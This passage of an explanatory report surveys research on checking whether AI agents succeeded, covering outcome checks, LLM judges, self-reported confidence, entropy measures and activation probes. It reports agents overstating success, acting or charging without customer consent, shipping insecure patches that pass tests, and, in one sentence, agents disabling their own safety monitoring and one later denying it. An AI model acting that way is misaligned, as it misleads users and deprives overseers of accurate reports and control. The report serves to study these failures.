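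Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs and found that agents often acted without checking the situation first. One user wanted captions during a lecture. Most agents turned them on in the phone's settings, but the phone was sending its output to an Apple TV with its own caption settings. Agents made this kind of mistake in 73% of the scenarios involving AirPlay, Apple's system for playing media on another device. In 58% of the scenarios that called for a temporary change, they failed to restore the user's earlier settings. One agent switched off the ocean sounds a user had chosen as background for reading and never switched them back on.

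These percentages don't measure how often agents fail at everyday requests. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and they chose the 156 runs because the agent had met some conditions and missed others. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and there are now stronger ones. The kinds of omission are more likely than the rates to apply to everyday requests and newer models.

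The caption case is awkward for someone designing a check, because comparing the phone before and after would show only one change, captions on, which is what the user asked for. Such a comparison can reveal unwanted changes, but not a missing change on a device that nobody thought to include. The agents that succeeded looked up where the media was playing before they touched any setting. They also tended to check the effect where the user would notice it, for instance by opening a caption preview. Agents skipped that kind of verification in 71% of the scenarios about media accessibility.

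The airline can do the same by reading the whole booking before changing it. If the booking includes a paid seat and a suitcase, both should move to the new flight, and if it includes a second passenger, the agent should ask about that person. But if the customer also has a hotel reservation for the original date, no check on the airline's own data will find the problem, because the airline has no record of the reservation.

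### Passing the check and failing the user

Software has unusually good outcome checks, because programmers write tests that run the code and compare its output with what they expect. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied the security flaws that such tests miss. They gave seven coding-agent systems 150 tasks that involved either producing a safe version of insecure code or repairing a known vulnerability, and obtained 1,030 usable traces. A security scanner and a risk score flagged 252 patches that had passed the checks on syntax and function. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures, including 39 in which the agent had fixed only part of the problem.

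In one task, an agent was supposed to secure a program that built a system command from outside input, which let attackers insert their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless input. They checked only that the program still worked, which it did before the agent began.

Failures of this kind, in which the agent left out a necessary protection, made up 82 of the 170. In 36, the agent added a protection that an attacker could get around. In the other 52, it introduced a new weakness, sometimes in configuration files or test code it had created while making the repair. Those files are side effects of the coding work, and a check limited to the repaired function won't cover them.

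The 170 cases don't give a general failure rate. All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers chose security tasks that would produce varied failures. The count is also incomplete, since nobody reviewed patches that the scanner and the risk score had passed. Several systems included an AI reviewer, which had let the confirmed failures through. This doesn't measure how good the reviewers were, because a flaw that a reviewer caught and corrected would not appear among the 170.

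A check can also read exactly the right records and still miss the harm. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct end state by breaking the procedure on the way. They had GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 handle simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and then gave the transcripts to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work. The judge looked for six kinds of violation:

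- actions that policy forbids
- false statements about policy
- false statements about retrieved data
- mismatches between what the agent said it did and what it did
- disregard of the customer's instructions
- unanswered questions

Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one. GPT-5 had the lowest share and Mistral-Large-3 the highest.

The benchmark gave full marks to two runs in which the agent did something the customer hadn't agreed to. In the first, an airline run, Kimi moved a customer to the correct flights and the database matched the expected result. But Kimi had told the customer that the second flight left at 5 pm, when the record listed 11 pm. It had also offered to pay the refund as a travel certificate, and when the system rejected that, it put $2,580 on a gift card without asking again. In the other run, the customer agreed to pay $69 and Mistral charged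 $209.

The airline could add two comparisons to its check to catch these errors. One compares every price, date and time in the agent's messages with the data it had retrieved. The other confirms that the customer agreed to the specific change and amount before the agent acted. Both need the trajectory as well as the database, because the final record doesn't show what the agent told the customer or what the customer accepted.

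As with ThinkingBox, the headline range includes cases where the customer wasn't failed, because some violations benefit the customer. Mistral, for example, offered a $100 certificate to someone who wasn't entitled to it. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases it flagged and confirmed 124, so its precision there was about 95%. They don't report how many violations it missed.

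Their reading also exposed a weakness in checks that expect the database to stay unchanged. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the rules made non-refundable. GPT-5 correctly refused, found another flight and got the customer's agreement to book it for $186. But the simulated customer's final message ended the conversation before the agent made the booking. The benchmark recorded a success because the database was unchanged. If the agent had booked the flight as agreed, the check would have failed it, because the task's writer had not foreseen a legitimate new booking.

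### When there is no state to read

Advice, explanations and drafts leave no database record, and there is usually no single correct version to compare them with. Software testers call this the oracle problem. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue that it is especially severe for AI agents, because one question can have several acceptable answers, and which ones are acceptable can depend on who is asking. A product manager and a lead engineer may need different explanations of the same fault.

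Parts of an answer are still checkable. A program can look up sources, repeat calculations and test the constraints that the user stated.

| Task | What software can check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on visa rules | Each claim agrees with the current official text | Whether those rules apply to this traveller |
| A loan comparison | The arithmetic is right and the interest rates match the lenders' pages | Whether the cheaper loan suits the borrower |
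| A research report | Every reference exists and every quotation appears in its source | Whether the sources support the conclusion |
| A 75-word set of directions | The length is right and the required items are present | Whether the reader can follow them |

Simple checks of this kind would have caught some of the failures described earlier. A search for each reference in Deloitte's report to the Australian government would have exposed the invented ones, and a word count would have shown that the directions for the teachers' meeting were too long.

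Errors can sometimes be detected even when the exact answer is unknown. Huo and colleagues recommend two techniques from software testing. Property-based testing checks that every output has some required feature, for example that the monthly amounts in a budget add up to the annual total. Metamorphic testing changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. If a tool calculates simple interest, doubling the loan should double the interest, and changing the borrower's name should make no difference. A violation shows that something is wrong, but consistent answers can all be wrong in the same way.

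Some requirements concern meaning and can't be reduced to a number or a lookup. Microsoft handles these by asking a language model one narrow question. In the quiet-room task, the agent has to warn the traveller that the hotel can't guarantee the room, which it can word in many ways. The model only has to decide whether the reply says that the preference depends on availability. Someone has to know in advance which question to ask, but a narrow question is easier to answer consistently than "Was this a good reply?", and people can check the model's answers against their own.

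Cao and colleagues' checks on statements also work without a database, as long as there is a text to compare the statements with. They note that a judge can't test whether an agent has followed or described a policy correctly if no formal policy exists, and that even when one does, the judge can't check expert norms that nobody has written down. Drafting a condolence letter or advising someone on whether to change jobs depends mostly on such unwritten norms. A program can confirm that the letter spells the name of the deceased correctly and is under a page long, but those checks cover very little of what the user wanted.

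## Asking a system whether it succeeded

After an assistant writes a condolence letter, the service has no record showing whether the letter succeeded, but it can ask the assistant how likely the letter is to do what the user wanted. Asking takes one extra message, requires no database access, and can be used for any task that people can describe in words. If the answers were reliable, the service could send low-rated work to a human reviewer and let the rest through.

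The service can ask at three points. Before the work, the airline agent has only the customer's message and the existing booking to go on. During the work, it might have changed the flight but not yet requested the refund. Afterwards, it has the whole trajectory, including its own closing message. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the quantity in question as a conditional probability:

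P(success | *I*) = the probability that an agent built on a given model completes the task, given the information *I*

Only *I* changes between the three points. The definition also allows one copy of a model to assess another copy's work, which is how Kaddour and colleagues reviewed finished work. In some other studies, the agent answers in the middle of its own run, with access to its history so far. Both methods use the model's written answer, whereas others estimate its confidence from token probabilities or internal activity.

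By this definition, an agent that will complete six of ten similar requests should start by estimating a 60% chance of success for each. As it works, its estimates should move towards 100% for the six it will complete and 0% for the four it won't, while their average stays at 60%. If all ten estimates rise or fall together, the average is wrong at some point, and the change doesn't help anyone find the four failures.

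### Three models review their own code

Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Three models wrote patches (proposed code changes), and the researchers used the benchmark's tests to determine which ones worked. The same models then estimated the chance of success. While making these estimates, they could read files and search the project's history, but they couldn't run the code or the tests.

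The table gives each model's average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | After the work, when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

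After reading the finished patches, the models overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points. With 100 tasks, chance can shift a measured success rate by about ten points either way, which is too little to explain these gaps. The models were also overconfident about failed tasks more often than they were underconfident about successful ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

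The models rated failures barely lower than successes. With a larger gap, a service could have tolerated the inflated ratings. In ordinary reviews after the work, the models gave 72% of the failed patches a rating of 70% or more, so a service that sent only patches rated below 70% to a human would have caught 28% of the failed patches. Consulting all three models wouldn't have helped much. Before the work, all three made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

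All three models ranked tasks by likelihood of success slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information. In one task, which involved a new dark-mode setting for a web browser, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the exact name the setting needed was unclear. After reading a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws attention away from what made the task difficult.

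That explanation fits the example, but the evidence for the general pattern is thin. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. These ranges overlap almost entirely, and the later one is consistent with either guessing or a moderately useful detector. The intervals are wide because each model solved only 22 to 35 of the tasks. The ranking of the methods is therefore still uncertain, although the overconfidence is well established.

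The models became less confident as they worked, but their estimates got no better at predicting which runs would succeed. Kaddour and colleagues asked each model to estimate its chance of success a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, below its true success rate of 27%. Its confidence dropped in 97% of runs, and GPT's dropped in 71%. The average estimates for runs that would succeed and runs that would fail stayed within five points of each other. Claude's confidence even fell slightly further in the successful runs, so an alarm triggered by falling confidence would have stopped successful runs at least as often as failing ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the other two.

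### Asking for bugs instead of approval

A reviewer asked whether a patch is correct may look mainly for reasons to say yes. Kaddour and colleagues therefore tried a prompt that told the model to find problems, such as unhandled cases and gaps, before estimating the chance of success.

The prompt worked well on a patch for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch was supposed to add another identifier to search results. An ordinary review noted that the new line matched the existing ones and gave the patch 85%. The bug-finding review followed the data further and found that a later function would drop the identifier before it reached the user. It gave the patch 25%, and the patch failed.

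Across all the tasks, the prompt reduced the share of failed patches rated 70% or higher from 72% to 45%, so flagging every patch rated below 70% would catch 55% of the failures instead of 28%. Expected calibration error, which groups estimates by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The more thorough review cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

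However, when most patches fail, any instruction that makes a model more pessimistic will improve its calibration, even if the model finds no additional bugs. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for working and failing patches. GPT's fell by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failing ones, so the prompt had lowered its estimates about equally for both, and its AUROC didn't improve. A simple statistical correction of the estimates from GPT's ordinary reviews reduced the calibration error to 0.01 without any search for bugs.

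Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working patches and 16 for failing ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. A useful review should lower estimates more for failing patches, as these did, so a lower average alone doesn't show that the reviews have improved. Both models' AUROCs rose, but neither difference was statistically significant, so anyone who adopts the prompt should repeat the comparison on their own data.

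Self-preference, a tendency to rate one's own work too highly, can't be the main cause of the overconfidence, because both models also overrated each other's patches. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches higher than Gemini's (74% against 51% on average), but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own (91% against 72%). GPT had solved more of the 100 tasks, so real differences in quality may explain some of the gap in ratings.

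A system's bias towards its own work matters more when it has to choose between that work and someone else's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet they preferred their own output to better work by people. The tendency isn't universal, since Claude Opus 4.7 marked down answers from its own family in the UXBench comparisons described earlier. Still, a service shouldn't rely on its assistant to decide whether its rewrite of a user's draft improves on the original. A judge from another model family avoids this bias, although it may have others.

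### Estimates from inside the run

A model that reviews someone else's patch lacks the experience of having written it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the agent doing the work whether it would succeed. Ten models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems. Each agent estimated its chance of success after every tool call and again after submitting its answer.

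Doing the work didn't help the agents much in telling success from failure. Only four of the ten models did so significantly better at the end than after their first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas in Kaddour and colleagues' study Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. The prompts may explain some of the difference, because Kaddour and colleagues told the assessor to consider signs of confusion. If the set-up can determine whether confidence rises or falls, a rise or fall is poor evidence of how the work is going.

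The Sonnet models' estimates were most informative early in the run. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they would complete than on tasks they would fail, but the failing runs later caught up. A service that uses such estimates might therefore detect failures better from how soon confidence rises than from the final number, though Barkan and colleagues didn't test this. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than models that don't.

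Self-assessment might be easier for robots because they can look at the results of their actions. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models from the second half of 2026, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model controlled a simulated person in a house and attempted the same 100 tasks, which ranged from simple gestures to sequences such as washing one's face and then eating bread. At every turn, the model received an image, a list of the visible objects, a description of its own condition and a record of its past actions. In about half of the runs, the simulator secretly interfered at least once, for example by making the model drop what it was holding.

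At each turn, the model reported which requirements it had met, what its last action had changed and which requirements it would meet by the end. After the run, it reported which ones it had met. It attached a probability to each report, and the simulator's records showed whether the report was correct.

All eight models judged the outcome more accurately after a run than before it, but they still overestimated how much they had completed, by 11 to 22 percentage points in the last third of their runs. Yang and colleagues think progress is harder to judge at that stage because some requirements are met and others aren't. The model has to check whether its latest action worked and whether earlier results still hold.

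Many of the errors came from treating an attempted action as a completed one. In one run, bread fell from the model's hand, and the model concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread. The bread was visible on the floor, and the description of the model's condition showed that its hunger hadn't changed. Another model picked up an eggplant instead of bread, ate it, and reported progress on the bread task with 96% confidence. Both models had access to the evidence they needed. Specific questions such as "Where is the bread now?" might have exposed these errors better than a question about progress.

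False reports of progress also affected later forecasts. When a model wrongly reported progress and changed its forecast at the same time, its estimate of final completion rose by 31 percentage points on average, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27 points.

The confidence figures in EmbodiedMonitor look much better than the coding results. After the run, they separated correct reports from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.86. But this measures whether the report was right, so an accurate admission of failure counts as correct. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, and a model could score well by giving higher confidence to its reports on gestures than to those on long sequences. The AUROCs were already 0.72 to 0.87 before the models had started the tasks, which suggests that much of the signal comes from recognising which tasks are difficult.

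### Asking about effort

Confidence may not be the best thing to ask a model about. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks, including mathematics, coding, translation and social reasoning. After answering a problem, a model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other items taken from a psychological theory of how people evaluate situations: its effort, understanding, ability and self-esteem, the pleasantness of the task, and the task's relevance to the model's goals.

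Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted errors better than confidence did. The best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC, depending on model type and task difficulty. This somewhat overstates what a service would gain, because the researchers chose the best rating after seeing the results. Of effort, ability and confidence, effort was the least overoptimistic. Pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance added little.

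Asking the model about effort worked best for problems that require reasoning. Asking about confidence or ability more often worked best for recalling facts, probably because a model can produce a wrong date as easily as a right one.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked language models to rate how hard they worked, without assuming that the rating describes an inner experience. Two results suggest that the rating reflects more than how difficult the question looks. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and the ratings remained largely predictive after the researchers controlled for an outside estimate of difficulty.

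The researchers also tested whether models would act on such assessments by letting them decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% of the hard questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, 32% of its answers were right, rising to 35% if it first considered its confidence and 39% if it first considered the effort required. Gemini 3 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.0% with the effort question, because it rarely made good choices about when to decline. Yet the ratings it gave beforehand helped predict which answers would be wrong. A service may therefore do better to collect the rating and decide for itself whether the model should answer.

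The study used questions with a single answer and did not try the effort question on an agent that had just changed a booking. Adding it to a test of such an agent would take little work.

### Correcting and training the estimates

A service that has checked some of its past runs can statistically correct a model's overconfidence. Yang and colleagues did this by fitting a curve that converts each model's stated confidence into its observed accuracy. On tasks left out of the fitting, the calibration error of reports made after the run fell from 35% to 14% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 33% to 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

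This correction keeps the reports in the same order of confidence, so it can't help a detector tell failures from successes. In one extreme case, it gave all of Gemini's reports on the effects of single actions nearly the same probability and reduced the calibration error to 0.03%. But the original confidence had separated right from wrong reports with an AUROC of only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

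Another approach is to show the model its own results. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming jobs in a row, paying an imaginary dollar for each success and charging one for each failure. They chose the jobs so that the model could complete about half of them, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. After each accepted job, they told the model whether it had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious and was accepting about half of the jobs by the fifth offer, whereas GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. Even the models that earned more usually did so by declining more jobs overall, and they improved little at telling which jobs they could complete.

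Training can also reward accurate estimates directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent state its confidence *c* at every step that the current attempt would eventually succeed. Once the attempt ended, the outcome *Y* was 1 for success or 0 for failure, and each step earned a reward based on

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

Under this rule, an agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting the probability of success it actually believes. Suppose an attempt has a 30% chance of success. An agent that says 30% can expect a reward of 0.79, the maximum, while one that says 90% can expect only 0.43. The agent also earned a reward for completing the task, so it couldn't do well by failing and predicting the failure.

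Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Four versions of the reward reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent still completed about 20% of its attempts. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that most attempts fail and lowering every estimate. But the estimates also became better at ranking successful attempts above failed ones. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

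An ordinary AUROC mixes comparisons between different tasks with comparisons between successful and failed attempts at the same task. Hathidara separated the two to find out what the agent had learned. After training, the agent could identify earlier which tasks it would fail, but it was not detectably better at identifying which attempts at the same task would fail. Within a single task, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and none of the direct comparisons showed a significant improvement.

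A second simulation, TextWorld, gave a more hopeful result. After the first action, the AUROC within a task rose by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.43). The gain shrank to 0.07 over the first three steps and disappeared over whole attempts. It is unclear why the signal is strongest at the start.

The distinction matters for the missing refund, which came from the same kind of request as many refunds that went through. Training might teach an airline agent that changes for three passengers often fail, and the airline could then send those requests to its staff. But to find the missing refund, the agent would have to recognise that this particular attempt had gone wrong, and training has so far improved that ability only briefly and in one simulation.

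Hathidara's results also provide a baseline for such a detector. Over whole attempts in ALFWorld, counting steps predicted failure at least as well as the trained agent's confidence did, because long attempts are usually failing. The step count doesn't help in the first few steps, but a self-assessment collected late in a run should at least beat it.

### Not knowing and not telling

An agent may falsely report success because it had no sign of a problem, as when the airline's system acknowledges a change and then loses it. It may also report success despite evidence of failure in its trajectory, as when the refund call returns an error and the agent announces a refund anyway. The bank agent that claimed to have updated an employee's access is closer to the second case. A single run can't show whether the model misunderstood the error or understood it and still reported success.

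The evidence suggests that models are overconfident mainly because they don't know how likely they are to succeed, rather than because they hide it. In Barkan and colleagues' job experiment, the models accepted and declined work in line with their stated estimates, and they lost money because those estimates were too high. A model with a better private estimate could have used it to earn more. The money was imaginary, though, so this shows only that the models' decisions matched their stated estimates.

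Some failures fall between the two causes because the model can find the problem but doesn't look for it. The ordinary review of the OpenLibrary patch missed a flaw that the same kind of review found when the prompt asked for bugs. There is no reason to think the model concealed anything in the ordinary review.

AI systems also sometimes misreport what they did. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

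Better information and closer questioning can help an agent that doesn't know it has failed. If an agent has the evidence and still reports success, training has to reward admitting failure more than claiming success. Hathidara's reward does this for ordinary failures, since a failed attempt earns 0.99 on the confidence term if the agent gave itself a 10% chance of success and 0.19 if it gave itself 90%. But someone must know the outcome to calculate the reward, so the method can't directly train an agent to disclose failures or actions that nobody discovers, and asking the agent about them again adds little.

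## Signals from inside the model and from repeated answers

A service can also look for signs of failure without asking the model how it did. It can read the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, compare several answers to the same question, or examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. These measurements may differ between right and wrong answers even if the model reports 90% confidence every time.

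### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across those tokens. It is zero when a single token has all the probability, and it rises as more tokens become plausible.

Averaging entropy over a whole answer can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose an assistant writes a 20-token sentence naming the US city with the most gun murders. The entropy is close to zero for 19 tokens and 1.5 nats for the city's name (a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). The average is only about 0.075 nats, which looks like near-certainty.

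In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) therefore combine the average with the highest value and compare the result with a reference distribution, so that scores from different models mean the same thing. In tests of ten models on eight sets of questions, their score detected wrong answers better than other methods that use one answer and no access to the model's internals. There was no statistically significant difference between it and methods that generate many answers.

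The evidence that token uncertainty helps detect failures is weaker for agents. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built monitors that use each step's output, the agent's actions and the uncertainty of its tokens. Removing the token data from the main monitor changed its AUROC by 0.000 on four collections of runs. One likely reason is that an agent that misreads a request can still write a predictable tool call.

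Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording. If a model splits its probability between "Baltimore" and "It was Baltimore", its token entropy will be higher than its uncertainty about the city.

### Agreement between several answers

Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the same question can produce different answers. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 detector, rests on the idea that answers based on knowledge agree with each other more than invented ones do. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced the same year and Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024, measures this disagreement. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy detects only some false answers, those that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations.

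The detector collects several answers and sorts them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, and a smaller language model usually makes that judgement. In the form that *HalluScan* (2026) gives, the entropy is then

H = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of the answers in group *k*. Suppose the software asks five times which US city had the most gun murders in 2019. Three answers name Baltimore in different words, one names Chicago and one St. Louis. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

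H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95 nats

The entropy is 0 if all five answers agree and ln 5, or about 1.61, if all five differ. This version only counts answers, so it works with any model that can be queried more than once. The version in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of such detectors, also weights each answer by its probability, so it needs the token probabilities.

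The 0.95 applies to the question as a whole, so it is the same whether the user saw "Baltimore" or "Chicago". *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to a single claim by generating 25 more answers and recording whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the entropy over those three groups. By that formula, a claim scores zero whether all 25 answers support it or all 25 contradict it, so anyone who uses the score should also check which group the answers fall into.

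Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, tried to detect likely errors even when a model's repeated answers agree. A model gives each possible token a raw score, then scales the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The scaling discards how high the scores were, so two questions can each produce five matching answers even though the raw scores were high for one and low for the other. They still grouped answers by meaning but used the raw scores instead of the probabilities, which improved detection on several benchmarks.

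Generating each answer several times multiplies the computation required, and the method is harder to use for actions. An airline can't book five flights to check whether the bookings agree, but it could have the model write the booking instruction five times and carry it out only if the flight, date and fare match. The studies above tested answers to questions, so it is unclear how well this works for tool calls.

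### Probes on a running agent

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. To train one, researchers record the activations from many past runs, label each run as a success or a failure, and fit the probe to give new activations a failure score. Each layer of the model produces a few thousand numbers for every token, so the researchers also have to choose which layer and token to use.

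Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes to identify agent runs that were going to fail and stop them early to save computing. Three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, played a text-based crafting game and shopped in a simulated online store. After each of the first six rounds, a probe read one layer's activations at the last token of the agent's action. In the crafting game, the probe's AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. In the store, its AUROC for one model rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. A scorer that used visible behaviour, such as error messages and token probabilities, was barely better than chance in the first round. It became informative around the third or fourth round, when over a third of the runs had ended.

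Ruan and colleagues use "recall" for the share of successful runs that pass all six checks, so a 90% recall target means a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Stopping the flagged runs saved 25% to 60% of the tokens at that rate and 14% to 45% at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, depending on the model and the environment. The share of failures caught can't be calculated from these savings, because a failure stopped in the first round saves more tokens than one stopped in the sixth. The false-alarm rate has to apply to the whole run, since two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs may together pass only 96%.

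Like Hathidara's overall scores, these AUROCs mix different tasks, so a probe can score well by detecting which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding tasks, one that an agent solved in nine of ten attempts and another that it solved in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts, but 0.50 within either task.

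They then trained probes on two larger open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, which had attempted each of 500 coding tasks ten times. The probes read the activations after one, three, five and ten turns. When the researchers compared only attempts at the same task, the average AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. The activations did, however, almost perfectly reveal which software project the agent was working on. For Laguna, the test could rule out an AUROC of roughly 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker signal.

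This result doesn't refute Ruan and colleagues, who tested different models on different tasks. No task appeared in both their training data and their test data, but a probe could still learn what hard tasks have in common. Their agents attempted every task four or eight times, so the data would allow the stricter comparison. Until somebody makes it, the 0.86 is better evidence that a probe can identify tasks an agent will probably fail than that it can identify a failing attempt. Model size may matter too, because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that visible behaviour predicts failure better for weaker agents than for stronger ones.

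More information may become available later in a run. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded activations throughout 22,714 runs by the same two models. They trained probes to tell whether the code at that point in the run would pass the benchmark's tests, and the best AUROC was 0.83. Other probes predicted the results of edits up to about 25 steps before the agent made them, though only somewhat better than chance at that distance. A coding service that has no tests to run could use such a probe to estimate whether a patch works. These scores also mix easy and hard tasks, so they probably overstate how well a probe can distinguish good from bad attempts at the same task.

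### A distance from normal runs

All of these probes learn from labelled failures, which a service with unreported failures may not have. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a detector that needs only successful runs, and tested it on agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. It reads the activations just before each action and measures how far they lie from the average over successful runs:

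*z*ₜ = ‖(*h*ₜ − *μ*) / *σ*‖ / √*d*

Here *h*ₜ is the list of *d* activations at step *t*, and *μ* and *σ* are their means and standard deviations over the successful runs. A step that scores 2 is typically about two standard deviations from the mean on each activation. The run's score is the score of its most unusual step.

The detector's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting steps and 0.551 for comparing a run's text with that of successful runs. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, Naagarajan and Streif put its precision at 25% if one run in 20 fails, and at 6% if one in 100 does. Those figures imply a recall of about 63%. In 1,000 runs with 50 failures, the detector would catch about 32 of the failures and raise 95 false alarms.

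That is optimistic for a case like the missing refund. The agent ran on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which failed 596 of 660 runs, mostly by giving up and often by handing the customer to a human. Among failures without any tool error, the AUROC fell to 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.72). The detector also did somewhat worse in most tests on arithmetic problems, where a failure was a confident wrong answer. Naagarajan and Streif think a wrong answer shifts the activations less than giving up does.

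### Whether a model can report its internal state

If a model's activations contain information about failure, the model might be able to report it without a probe. *Asking a system whether it succeeded* gave poor results, but possibly because the model reports its internal state badly. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) supports that explanation. Probes on a model that forecasts events recovered a well-calibrated confidence, while its stated probabilities were distorted. The paper attributes overconfidence more to poor self-report than to poor self-knowledge.

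Good calibration is weak evidence of self-knowledge, though, because fitting a probe to known outcomes can produce it, just as fitting a curve to stated confidence did. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is better evidence, but results vary. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), probes on activations told them apart with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of a calibrated confidence score. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86, which wrong answers a model would correct when researchers had substituted those answers for the model's own. It did substantially worse on wrong answers the model had produced itself.

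Introspection research tests more directly whether a model can report its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations that distinguish a word such as "dust" from other words, added them to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models during an unrelated conversation, and asked each model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model reported one.

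The model had been told what to look for, and a deployed agent would not have that instruction. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and stresses that injected activations are unlike anything that occurs in normal use.

In another experiment, closer to failure detection, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the activations for "bread" to the preceding text, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model can sometimes check what it wrote against an earlier internal state. Such a check might catch an agent that meant to book the 15th and typed the 14th, but not one that misread the date and booked the 14th as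 planned.

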